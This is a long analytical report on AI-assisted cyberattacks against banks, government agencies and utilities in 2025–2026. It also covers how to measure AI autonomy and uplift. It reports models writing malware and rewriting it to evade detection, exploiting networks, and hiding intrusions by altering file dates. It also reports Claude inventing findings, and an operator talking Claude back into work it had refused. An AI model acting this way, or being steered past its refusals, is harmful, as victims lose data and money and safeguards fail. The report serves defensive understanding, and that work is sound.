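| Who reported it | The affected firms, the financial regulator and CrowdStrike | CERT-In and I4C | Straiker |
| Evidence they held | Firms' own logs, and session records from the attacker's servers | Forensic analysis, threat hunting and reports from victims | The group's scripts, model configurations and database of stolen information |
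| Claimed role of AI | Agents took part in at least some of the attacks | Agents cut the time from entry to impact from days to a few hours | Several models analysed targets, developed attacks and coordinated the operation |
| Confirmed harm | About 473,000 leaked records and 1 billion won stolen, not all of it linked to AI | Unauthorised transfers, some worth tens of millions of rupees; no published total | A store of stolen credentials and account data; the figure of 400 counts targets, not breaches |
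| Independent confirmation | Firms and the regulator confirmed the breaches; CrowdStrike separately documented the use of AI in some | I4C's advisory supports CERT-In's, but the two agencies issued it jointly | Press reports rely on Straiker |

The South Korean case has the best evidence, because separate organisations established the harm and the use of AI. In India, the same officials are the source for both. They had good access, but outsiders have little evidence for checking their conclusions. The evidence from Latin America covers the attackers' tools in detail but includes little about the victims.

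Attacks in more than one country have used the same software. According to The Hacker News, CERT-In linked Crafty Falcon to several tools, including ARTEX, the main tool in the South Korean attacks, and PentAGI, on which CyberCartel built its system. The overlap suggests that criminals can now easily get a ready-made attack system. It does not mean that one group was behind all three campaigns, because CERT-In found large numbers of copies running in several countries, some under new names.

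The attackers also seem to have had very different abilities. CrowdStrike considered the person behind the South Korean attacks unskilled, whereas CyberCartel's members had been attacking banks for years before they used agents. AI may have let the South Korean attacker do something new, while helping CyberCartel do more of what it already did.

### Was South Korea the first case?

Some press reports have called the South Korean attacks the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector, which is true only if earlier attempts are excluded. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code as an agent against about thirty organisations, including financial institutions. Only a small number of those intrusions succeeded, and Anthropic did not name the victims, so the case does not show that agents had breached a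 bank.

The Latin American evidence also points to an earlier date. The testing reports in CyberCartel's database go back to May 2026, and Straiker saw the database six days before the Shinhan Bank breach of 30 September. If Straiker is right about what the records are, CyberCartel's agents were targeting financial firms months before the attacks in South Korea, although the public learned of the agents' activity three weeks later. It is uncertain when the attacks in India began. CERT-In issued its first warning on 9 October, but attacks on firms must have begun before then to prompt it. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reports that AI-assisted attacks have also hit financial firms in Brazil.

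South Korea was, however, the first of the three autumn cases to become public.

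## Has AI been used against water, energy, transport and other essential services?

Attackers have used AI models against water, energy and transport organisations as well as banks. In the known cases, the models mostly helped them explore office networks and steal data. By early December 2026, no public case showed AI causing a physical outage, such as a power cut or an interrupted water supply. The two closest cases were an attack in Poland that stopped a turbine, though investigators reported no sign of AI in it, and an incident at an Australian energy utility in which a model put a firewall out of action.

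### The Mexican government campaign

The break-ins at nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026 became known when Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, recovered the attacker's working files. The company published a first account on 24 February and a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science. Check Point Research reports that the files, which came from servers the attacker controlled, contained 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands that the AI carried out. This leaves little doubt that the attacker used AI.

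The targets included the federal tax authority, the National Electoral Institute, Mexico City's civil registry and several state governments, according to the security news site OODA Loop. Thomson Reuters reports that the breach exposed 195 million taxpayer records and 52 million directory entries at the tax authority alone. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the taxpayer records probably include companies, people who have died, or duplicates. The attacker also sought the private keys for Mexico's official electronic signature, which people use to sign tax returns and other documents. Someone who stole a person's key and its password could sign documents as that person.

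Live Science also lists 15.5 million vehicle records with number plates, names and addresses. Check Point Research adds patient files and electoral infrastructure. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*, citing Bloomberg, mentions voting information and civil-registry files. Copied voter information can help criminals impersonate voters, but it doesn't let anyone change an election result.

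Accounts differ on how many people were behind the campaign. Check Point Research describes a single operator, while Live Science describes a small group. Either would be very few people for thefts on this scale.

### A water utility in Monterrey

The same attacker also broke into the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to help examine this intrusion. Dragos studied more than 350 files, mostly AI-written scripts, and published its findings in *AI in the Breach*. Its longer report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, counts 11 government organisations in the campaign besides the utility, while Gambit counted nine. The counts may differ because the two companies grouped government bodies differently.

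The attacker entered the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to survey it. Claude identified a server that passes data between the industrial systems and the office computers, and marked it as a valuable target. Staff can also use its software to monitor and control industrial equipment. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had been looking for such equipment or knew much about it. Claude then searched the manufacturer's documentation and made many automated login attempts, all of which failed. Dragos saw no further evidence that the attacker had breached the control network.

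The intruder therefore reached a system bordering operational technology but did not get into it. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) called the episode a "sophisticated takeover attempt", which overstates the evidence, because the methods were well known and a password was enough to stop them. It is more worrying that the model identified the server within hours, when an attacker working by hand would usually need much longer.

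Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial control networks, concludes that utilities need to monitor these networks as well as protect them. But it also reports, against its commercial interest, that current models gave attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems and that its investigations had not found autonomous AI disrupting infrastructure.

### Unit 42's two clusters

In September 2026, Unit 42 described two further sets of intrusions. The first affected a transport organisation, federal ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The second affected financial organisations in Brazil, where the attackers probably got in through an email with a fake CV in February. Unit 42 treats the two as separate, although they shared some relay servers.

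In both cases, AI seems to have helped mainly after the attackers were inside, by speeding up their troubleshooting. During an intrusion in April, the Mexican group repeatedly failed to copy files containing passwords. It then ran a series of numbered scripts, each correcting problems in the previous one, until it found a workaround. The Brazilian group tried nine versions of one program within two hours.

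People also number their scripts and fix them by trial and error, so these traces alone are weak evidence of AI. Unit 42 had a better clue in the Mexican case, where the attackers' server ran a chat program for working with several models and they had left it open to the internet. Unit 42 inferred that they had relied on models to write the workarounds. In its summary, Unit 42 makes the broader claim that both groups used AI to "orchestrate operations", but its evidence is mostly about fixing things that did not work.

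Unit 42 describes thefts from office systems but does not report that anyone reached the controls of a water system or transport network.

Several security firms have described similar activity in the region under different names, which makes it easy to count the same attackers twice. CloudSEK's "Operation Escaneo" is the same activity as Unit 42's Mexican cluster. CloudSEK concluded with high confidence that the attacker was "following the same footsteps" as the one behind the Mexican government breaches, which could equally mean imitation or a shared identity. Trend Micro tracks two AI-assisted campaigns against Latin American governments and financial organisations, one by Spanish speakers and one by Portuguese speakers, and thinks separate groups run them. Those groups may include some of the attackers already described.

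### Poland's energy sites

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers tried to destroy computers and control devices in Poland. They hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, and an unrelated manufacturing company. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyber response teams, published the official investigation in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

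CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably generated part of a program used against the manufacturing company, but it reported no AI-generated code at the energy sites. The program overwrites files so that nobody can recover them. The part in question differed in style from the rest and contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. Its method looked like a shortcut but was slower than overwriting each file completely.

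At the energy sites, the attackers used a different destructive program, and CERT Polska reported no sign of AI in it. The attackers damaged controllers at the wind and solar farms, so the grid operators lost contact with the sites and could no longer control them remotely. The farms kept generating electricity, and the national grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped. At the large heat plant, security software stopped the program after it had started running on more than 100 machines.

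The most serious physical effect became public only in August 2026, in CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The attack shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a smaller plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The attackers had got in through a mobile data network that connected the plant to the electricity distributor, and had explored the plant's control network for a week. On 29 December they switched several industrial controllers to "stop" and locked them with a password.

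Staff first suspected a mistake by contractors working at the site. They reset the controllers and reloaded the software from backups while the attackers were still in the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The follow-up does not mention AI. CERT Polska found that the attackers had automated some of their changes, but an ordinary script can do that. There is no evidence that AI helped, though it could have done so without leaving a trace, particularly since many of the logs were lost in the attack and the repairs.

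### Other cases in 2026

In late June, a suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code against six organisations, including an Australian energy utility. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*, which summarises research by Gambit, Claude tried and failed to change the utility's firewall settings. It then downloaded the whole configuration, edited it and uploaded the new version. After that, nobody could reach the firewall. The article presents this as a mistake by the model and reports no loss of energy supply.

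This is the clearest case so far of a model itself breaking something at a utility, though only a piece of network equipment. It shows that an attacker who only wants to steal data can cause a disruption by accident. Ransomware operators usually prefer to choose when systems stop working.

A group linked to Iran attacked the Los Angeles public transport authority, LA Metro, in March. LA Metro detected the intrusion on 16 March, and it affected mainly administrative systems, according to *The Los Angeles Metro's internal systems have experienced a security incident*, a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers reached LA Metro’s rail-yard control display in March* reports that the group gained access to the display, and that Gambit says it traced 700 gigabytes of stolen files to the group's server. The display showed the positions of rail cars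 and which tracks were occupied, according to the railway magazine RT&S. Access to it did not necessarily allow the group to move trains, and rail and bus services ran throughout.

The evidence of AI use comes from another victim of the same campaign. On 2 April, the hackers deleted databases and backups belonging to Agnik, which runs a car-tracking service. Gambit analysed a video the hackers released and found that they had used ChatGPT to improve their scripts, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Agnik shut the service down and said it had not permanently lost a significant amount of data. AI may therefore have contributed to an outage, but only of an online service. The hackers' use of ChatGPT elsewhere does not make the LA Metro intrusion an AI attack.

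Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, suspected of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who used Claude in a series of thefts. At an airline, they accessed systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. If true, they had control of physical equipment, though equipment far less critical than a power station. Anthropic can see what its users asked for and what Claude did, but it is less able to verify criminals' claims about a victim's systems.

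The evidence for other sectors is thin. Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage operation used Claude against targets including government agencies concerned with shipping, but does not report an attack on port operations. In telecoms, one of the suspected ShinyHunters criminals had about 400,000 customer records from a telecoms or internet company in a searchable collection of French data, but Anthropic does not say that AI helped to steal them. The main health example is the patient files in Mexico.

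| Case | Furthest point reached | Known role of AI | Effect on the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican government agencies | Office IT | Much of the technical work | Data theft |
| Monterrey water utility | A system bordering operational technology | Found the system and tried to log in | No known interruption |
| Unit 42's Mexican cluster | Office IT | Probably repaired failing scripts | Data theft |
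| Australian energy utility | Office IT and a firewall | Explored the network and changed the firewall | Firewall unreachable; no known loss of supply |
| Energy company with home chargers | Control of chargers, by the criminals' own account | Helped the group with its intrusions | No known interruption |
| LA Metro | Office IT and a display of train positions | No sign of AI | Office systems offline; trains and buses ran |
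| Polish wind and solar farms | Control of equipment | No sign of AI | Remote control lost; generation continued |
| Smaller Polish heat plant | Control of equipment | No sign of AI | Turbine stopped briefly; customers kept heat and power |

Intruders controlled equipment only in cases with no sign of AI, apart from the criminals' claim about the chargers. Gambit is the original source for the Mexican government, Monterrey, Australian and Los Angeles cases, so much of what the public knows about AI in attacks on essential services depends on one start-up's work. The Monterrey case is better supported than the others because Dragos examined the files itself.

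### What an intruder has to know about a plant

Office networks are similar enough that a method that works in one company will often work in another. Industrial plants differ much more. Two waterworks may use the same make of controller, one to run a pump and the other to open a valve. An intruder who wants a particular physical effect has to know which device controls which machine, what the process can tolerate, which safety systems will step in, and how staff will respond when something looks wrong, and little of this is in public manuals.

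How much an attacker needs to know depends on the aim. The attackers in Poland could wreck controllers at wind farms without understanding much about wind power, and the turbines kept turning. To stop the steam turbine at the heat plant, they first had to find the right controllers, which helps to explain the week of exploration. CERT Polska reports that they still failed to connect to some of the motor drives, most likely because their reconnaissance was incomplete. Making a plant run dangerously would take far more knowledge than stopping it. The outage was short because the operators knew their plant and had backups.

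Models can already supply some of the expertise an intruder lacks. In Monterrey, Claude recognised industrial software that the attacker had apparently never asked about. Jay Deen of Dragos told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI had "rapidly interpreted an unfamiliar environment". Dragos expects attackers to need less expertise as models get better at understanding industrial equipment and the links between plants and offices.

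Competitions provide some support for this. Alias Robotics' *Case Studies* reports that the company's AI system, working automatically, solved 32 of the 34 challenges in an industrial-security contest that Dragos held in 2025. The company is describing its own product, and a contest is easier in important ways than attacking a real plant, because the organisers make sure that each puzzle has a solution and a wrong move does not alert an engineer. But models have improved a great deal since 2025, so today's models would probably do at least as well on puzzles of this kind.

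A model would find it harder to supply the details of a particular plant, because they were never in its training data, but it could extract them from stolen documents. The Polish attackers looked for emails and files about control systems and the modernisation of industrial networks, and a model could sort through large collections of these much faster than a person. Attackers already use models this way for business data. In one of the June intrusions, the operator asked which databases mattered most, and Claude ranked them, according to Help Net Security. Asking the same about a utility's engineering drawings would be an obvious next step, though none of these cases shows an attacker doing so.

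Drawings can be out of date, and a model can misread them. Accuracy matters less to an intruder who only wants to cause damage, but one who wants a precise effect would have to check the model's conclusions against the live plant, and could be noticed or stop the wrong machine while doing so.

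## Which parts of an attack do AI models carry out, and how much human direction do they need?

AI models have taken part in every stage of an intrusion, from studying the target to sorting the stolen data. They most often help attackers prepare, for example by writing malicious programs. In most documented cases people still chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data, and many attackers also directed the model step by step.

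### Preparing the tools

AI agents can write malware and test whether security software recognises it without touching a victim's systems. The security company Sophos (2026) describes an operation in which around a dozen agents wrote malware and tested it against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. The agents produced nearly 80 modules and more than 70 techniques for avoiding detection, and saved every result so that the next round could improve on it. The operator later used the output to steal data and deploy ransomware.

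According to Anthropic, a Russian espionage group used AI agents to check continuously whether security products had started to detect its programs. When a product caught one, the agents rewrote the program until it escaped detection again. Other automated processes registered web addresses, sent deceptive emails and watched for victims who responded. The group's members mainly refined the instructions for these processes, but they still chose each target.

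Models can also help attackers find vulnerabilities. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it against many organisations at once. It exploited a flaw in a popular system administration tool that let someone with a valid username and password skip the second login check.

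Google had high confidence that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it did not think the model was its own, Gemini. The code was full of tutorial-style comments, followed a textbook layout and included an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the exploit. Google adds that the flaw was a logic error, a kind that models are increasingly good at spotting and conventional scanners tend to miss, but experienced people also find such errors.

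Google told the software's maker, which issued a fix, and says its discovery "may have prevented" the mass attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' mistakes in implementing the exploit probably interfered with its use.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that used AI agents to look for flaws in network equipment. The agents examined the equipment's software, identified possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on laboratory copies. One such process found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group built the process and chose the products, but the agents searched around the clock, including while the group's members were away.

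### Finding a way in

Reconnaissance suits language models because much of it is reading. Google has seen attackers ask models for the staff hierarchies and outside suppliers of large companies, especially in finance, security and human resources. Attackers can use the answers to write phishing emails to people with valuable access. One attacker tried to find out the exact make of computer a target used.

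In these examples a person asks a question and uses the answer. Agents can do the technical part of reconnaissance with less direction. Google describes a suspected Chinese group that used agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents recorded what they learned about the target's exposed systems and used that record to choose the next scanning tool.

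Agents can also repeat a successful method on many targets. According to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking criminal broke into one AI company's testing environment and then tried similar techniques on about thirty others in roughly four days. The agents adapted the method slightly for each company. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

In another case, agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a human attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built the agents from a coding chatbot and instructions the attacker had written. The agents then fixed errors and changed network addresses without an operator.

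An attack can compromise many victims even when the AI model only assists the operator. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes an operation called Bissa Scanner, with more than 900 confirmed compromises. An ordinary scanning program found and exploited vulnerable websites, while Claude Code helped the operator understand the scanner's code, fix faults and decide which victims were most valuable.

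### Inside the network

After breaking in, an intruder has to make sense of unfamiliar systems, and attackers have delegated much of this work to models. Dragos reports that in the campaign against the Mexican government, Claude wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for exploring networks, collecting credentials and moving between systems. It revised the program during the intrusion whenever something failed. OpenAI's GPT models analysed the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish, and the attacker used the results to give Claude new tasks.

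Some attackers give the model only a general goal at this stage. Anthropic describes a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters who took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. In intrusions like this, the operator often did not understand the victim's systems and left the details to the model.

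Other attackers direct the model much more closely. In the June 2026 intrusions that Help Net Security covered, the operator asked Claude to back up databases on two servers. Claude made the copies, transferred one to the operator's machine and deleted that copy from the victim's server. In another of the intrusions, Claude refused to continue because it was working on a live system without confirmed permission. The refusal created extra work for the operator, who had to start a new session and persuade Claude to resume.

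Models can also carry out much of an email fraud. Check Point Research describes EvilTokens, a service that criminals can buy. After a victim has been tricked into giving access to a mailbox, models read up to 5,000 emails, pick out account numbers, payment amounts and deadlines, and draft fraudulent messages in the victim's style. The buyer needs no knowledge of AI and gives little direction, because the makers of the service did much of the work in advance, including choosing the models and writing their instructions.

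There is less evidence of models carrying out deliberate disruption. The firewall failure at the Australian energy utility was apparently a mistake.

### What 832 banned accounts show

Individual cases do not show which uses are common, because companies tend to publish the most striking ones. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic (2026), examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts. The study leaves out other accounts banned in the same period that lacked enough detail to classify.

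For each account, Anthropic summarised the activity, extracted the techniques from that summary and matched them to the ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 attacker goals in the version of ATT&CK then in use.

The 832 account holders used Claude mainly to prepare attacks. Of these, 574 (69%) used it to develop tools or other capabilities, nearly all of them malicious software. About 65% used it to disguise files or code, and 56% to collect data from a compromised computer. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between systems inside a network.

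The figure for movement inside networks may be low because attackers prefer to do that work themselves, because Anthropic bans many of them before they get that far, or because some users never break into anything. The study records what people used Claude for, so it may include people who wrote malicious programs but never attacked anybody with them.

Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential impact. Anthropic added these components instead of multiplying them so that an account could still score highly when one was missing, for example when a working malicious program had no known victim. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an attack succeeded.

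The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Use of Claude to list the user accounts on a system rose by 8.9%, and its use for automated removal of data rose by 6.2%. Its use for tool development fell by 12%, and for phishing by 8.6%. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves, so the range of tasks did not widen, but more of the tasks belonged to attacks already under way.

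Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. If Anthropic became better at recognising activity inside networks, more of it would appear in the study even if attackers behaved as before. The way cases were selected could have a similar effect, because someone who works with Claude throughout a long intrusion leaves more activity to classify than someone who asks for one script.

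The people who moved between systems had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues call this movement the strongest marker of a high-risk user, but their scoring gives such activities particular weight, which partly explains the result. Their finding that technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the other parts of the score is more informative. It suggests that a provider watching only its most skilled users would miss much of the dangerous activity.

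The study cannot show how common these uses are among attackers in general, because it leaves out people who avoided detection, used another company's model or ran an open-weight model on their own machines. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, but that figure does not measure how many attackers use coding agents overall.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the suspected Chinese state group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations in 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the targets included financial institutions, technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September.

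A person began by entering a target. The group's own software then divided the attack into small tasks, so that each looked legitimate by itself, and passed them to several copies of Claude. Claude surveyed the target's systems, looked for vulnerabilities, and wrote and tested an exploit. It then reported its findings, and a person decided whether to go ahead.

Once inside, Claude collected credentials, worked out which systems each one gave access to, and moved through the network. People reviewed the credentials and authorised access to especially sensitive systems. Claude then searched databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence, and a person approved what to take. Claude kept written records throughout, which let one operator take over from another.

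Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and people did the rest. In its example of finding and exploiting a vulnerability, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In its example of stealing a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. If Claude's shorter times match the operator's shorter times, and the longer times also match, the operator's share of the total working time would be only about 3 to 5% in these examples.

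Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. The pace peaked at several operations per second, faster than any person could type instructions, which is strong evidence of automation. It does not show exactly how the work was divided between the AI and people, and Anthropic did not publish the counts behind its percentage.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic says that the attackers had to check every result carefully, and regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Reviews of two to twenty minutes leave little time for such checks, so the attackers either did some of the checking separately or missed some of the false claims.

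#### Doubts about the evidence

Several security researchers were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that let others look for the same attack. CyberScoop reports that he also said the techniques were standard and defenders could already detect them. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article published soon after the disclosure, makes the same point about missing indicators.

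Others doubted the degree of autonomy. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Daniel Card called the disclosure "a marketing stunt". Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe the attackers could get models to do what nobody else could.

The complaint about standard techniques does little to weaken Anthropic's account, because Anthropic itself reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on publicly available tools and claimed that Claude operated them. The lack of indicators is a more serious problem, because it leaves outsiders dependent on a company that sells the model and promotes it for cyber defence.

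Anthropic's report answers this only in part. It acknowledges that the company could see only how the group used Claude. It also says Anthropic shared information with affected organisations, authorities and industry partners. Sharing this information may have helped the victims, but it did not let independent researchers check the findings. Anthropic's September 2026 report does include indicators for several newer cases.

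Later cases have made Tentler's objection less persuasive. Check Point Research notes that the Mexican campaign had a similar structure to GTG-1002 but left records that investigators outside Anthropic recovered. According to Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Anthropic investigated those findings, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. The Mexican records show that attackers could get Claude to carry out thousands of commands on real networks, though they do not confirm what happened in GTG-1002.

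### How to measure autonomy

The Mexican records also make it possible to test what a figure such as "80 to 90%" means. Across 34 sessions, they contain 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands that the AI carried out. That is an average of about 4.9 commands per prompt and 32 prompts per session.

If each prompt counts as one human action and each command as one AI action, the AI carried out 5,317 of the 6,405 actions in the Mexican case, or 83%. This is within the range that Anthropic gave for GTG-1002, a campaign it described as largely autonomous. Yet the attacker in the Mexican case gave a new instruction after about every five commands, so an AI can carry out a high share of the actions under close human direction. Anthropic may have calculated its share differently, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.

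One human instruction usually takes many commands to carry out, which raises the AI's share of the actions in an attack. A thief might ask an agent to find a bank's loan files. The agent lists the folders, opens two of them, corrects a mistyped name and searches again. That is five commands, but the thief made the important decision. Failures also raise the AI's share. A model that tries 500 wrong passwords adds 500 actions to its total without getting any further.

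The number of commands per prompt better indicates how long a model works between instructions. But it is an average, and the Mexican figure of 4.9 could combine many questions that led to no commands with a few requests that led to hundreds. Using it to measure human direction also assumes that a person wrote each prompt. Google saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities, which suggests that a program sent them.

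Standing instructions also make it harder to measure how much human direction a model needs. The Mexican attacker gave Claude penetration-testing notes that carried over between sessions. After gaining full control of a civil registry server, Claude collected password data and altered file dates to hide the intrusion, although nobody had asked for those steps at the time. Check Point Research found this consistent with the notes. Counting prompts would attribute the steps to Claude's own initiative, even though the attacker had already supplied the methods.

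Counting human decisions avoids some of these problems because it ignores the small steps. In GTG-1002, people approved the move to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data. However, such decisions are hard to count from logs because a record of an approval does not show whether the operator studied the findings or simply agreed. Choosing a victim also matters more than approving another scan, though each would count as one decision.

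| Measure | GTG-1002 | Mexican government campaign | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of actions | 80 to 90%, by Anthropic's estimate | About 83%, if every prompt and command counts equally | Rises when a model works in small steps or fails often |
| Commands per prompt | No published figure | About 4.9 | Hides variation and ignores standing instructions |
| Human decisions | Approvals at several points; no published total | Unknown, as some of the 1,088 prompts may have been routine | Logs do not show how much thought went into a decision |

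The decisions are the most useful of the three for judging how much a person still directed an attack, provided investigators say what each decision was about. Anthropic's September 2026 report takes roughly this approach. Its cases range from conversations about code to agents that attacked several victims in parallel for hours or days, and it finds that people generally kept control of choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. CyberCartel's system for letting models choose targets would be an exception if it worked as configured.

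None of these measures shows how harmful an attack was. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it investigated. Greater autonomy mainly lets a small group attack more victims at once. One French-speaking activist used agents against 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into at least 14 of them.

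## How much do AI models add to what attackers could already do?

Uplift depends on what the same attacker could have done without a model. If a thief empties ten accounts with an AI agent's help and could have emptied nine alone, the uplift is one account, though a news report would probably mention all ten. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. A model can also waste an attacker's time, as Claude did in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign by reporting passwords that did not work.

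AI models can increase an attacker's skill, speed or scale, or lower their costs, but one gain does not guarantee the others. A beginner who spends a month breaking into one shop with a chatbot's advice has gained skill and little else. A gang of experienced hackers that goes from 30 targets to 300 has gained scale, though none of its members can do anything new. Greater speed gives defenders less time to notice an intruder, and cost affects which victims are worth attacking.

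### Why incident reports rarely settle the question

Investigators can only estimate what an attacker would have done without a model. Carrier Management (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in hours, where a human would probably have needed weeks. Only the agents' time comes from an actual event. CERT-In found that agents cut the time attacks take in India from days to hours, but it did not compare the same attack with and without AI either.

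The published cases are also a skewed sample, because they come mostly from attackers who left their records exposed or were caught by an AI company. Someone who tried a model, found it useless and went back to older methods would not appear in them. General statistics on data breaches do not correct this skew. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), notes that such data reveal more about the type of incident than about the tools, partly because "attackers do not self-report".

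Researchers can supply the missing comparison with an experiment that randomly assigns people to work with or without a model.

### People with and without a model

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with 40 people. They paired participants mainly by penetration-testing experience and randomly chose one from each pair to use an AI coding agent running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The others could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours and an identical copy of a network. Only one part of the network was open to the outside, so participants had to break in there before they could reach the internal machines.

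The researchers accepted a finding only if records of the test supported it. Experts graded the resulting 128 distinct findings from 1 point for harmless information to 8 for complete control of a machine.

The people with the model made more valid findings on more machines than the people without it, and more of them got results on internal systems. But the highest individual score went to someone without the model. When the researchers let the same model work alone on the same network, it did not gain a foothold on any internal machine.

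The participants gave the model a lot of direction. The researchers analysed 1,131 interventions, about 57 for each participant with the model, or one every eight or nine minutes. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users of stronger models also had to intervene, and the results may depend on how well people direct and check the work.

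Participants with the model also tested far more systems without permission. This is a concern for companies that hire penetration testers, but it matters little for criminal attacks, which are unauthorised anyway. Participants who used the same model tended to follow similar paths through the network, which might help defenders. If criminals do the same, security teams could learn to recognise the paths that users of a popular model tend to take.

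This experiment is much better evidence of uplift than any incident report, because the two groups differed only in their access to a model. It measured how far people got in one network in a fixed time, so its results are mainly about skill and speed. It provides little evidence about scale, because nobody had to choose between attacking one company and attacking fifty. The volunteers also had no reason to fear the police, and a stronger model might have produced a larger difference.

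### Models alone on simulated networks

Most tests measure what a model can do by itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find and exploit a planted flaw to retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected organisations, solved 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. Citing a later AISI report, Aldasoro and colleagues give 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out a few weeks after Mythos Preview. Restricting access to Mythos Preview therefore did not keep this level of ability scarce for long.

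Each of those tasks tests a separate skill. AISI also built a simulated company network where the attacker has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. This would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, Mythos Preview's result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

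Mythos Preview at first failed to complete AISI's simulated power plant, getting stuck in the office part of the network. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the version Anthropic gave to its partners later completed it in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, argues that recent models are in line with long-term trends and not a sudden jump, and cites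 a forecast of scores on a software engineering test that turned out roughly right. But models' attack skills can improve suddenly while their ordinary programming improves steadily, so AISI's measurements are the more relevant evidence.

#### How a test network differs from a defended one

AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and lack many of the security tools a bank would run. Models are not penalized for setting off alarms. On a real network, one clumsy scan might lead a security team to disconnect the machine it came from, which would end the attack. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access.

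AISI's simulations begin inside the network, whereas Yu and colleagues required participants to break in from outside. This difference may partly explain why Mythos Preview could take over a whole network while the DeepSeek model reached no internal machine, though the models and networks also differed.

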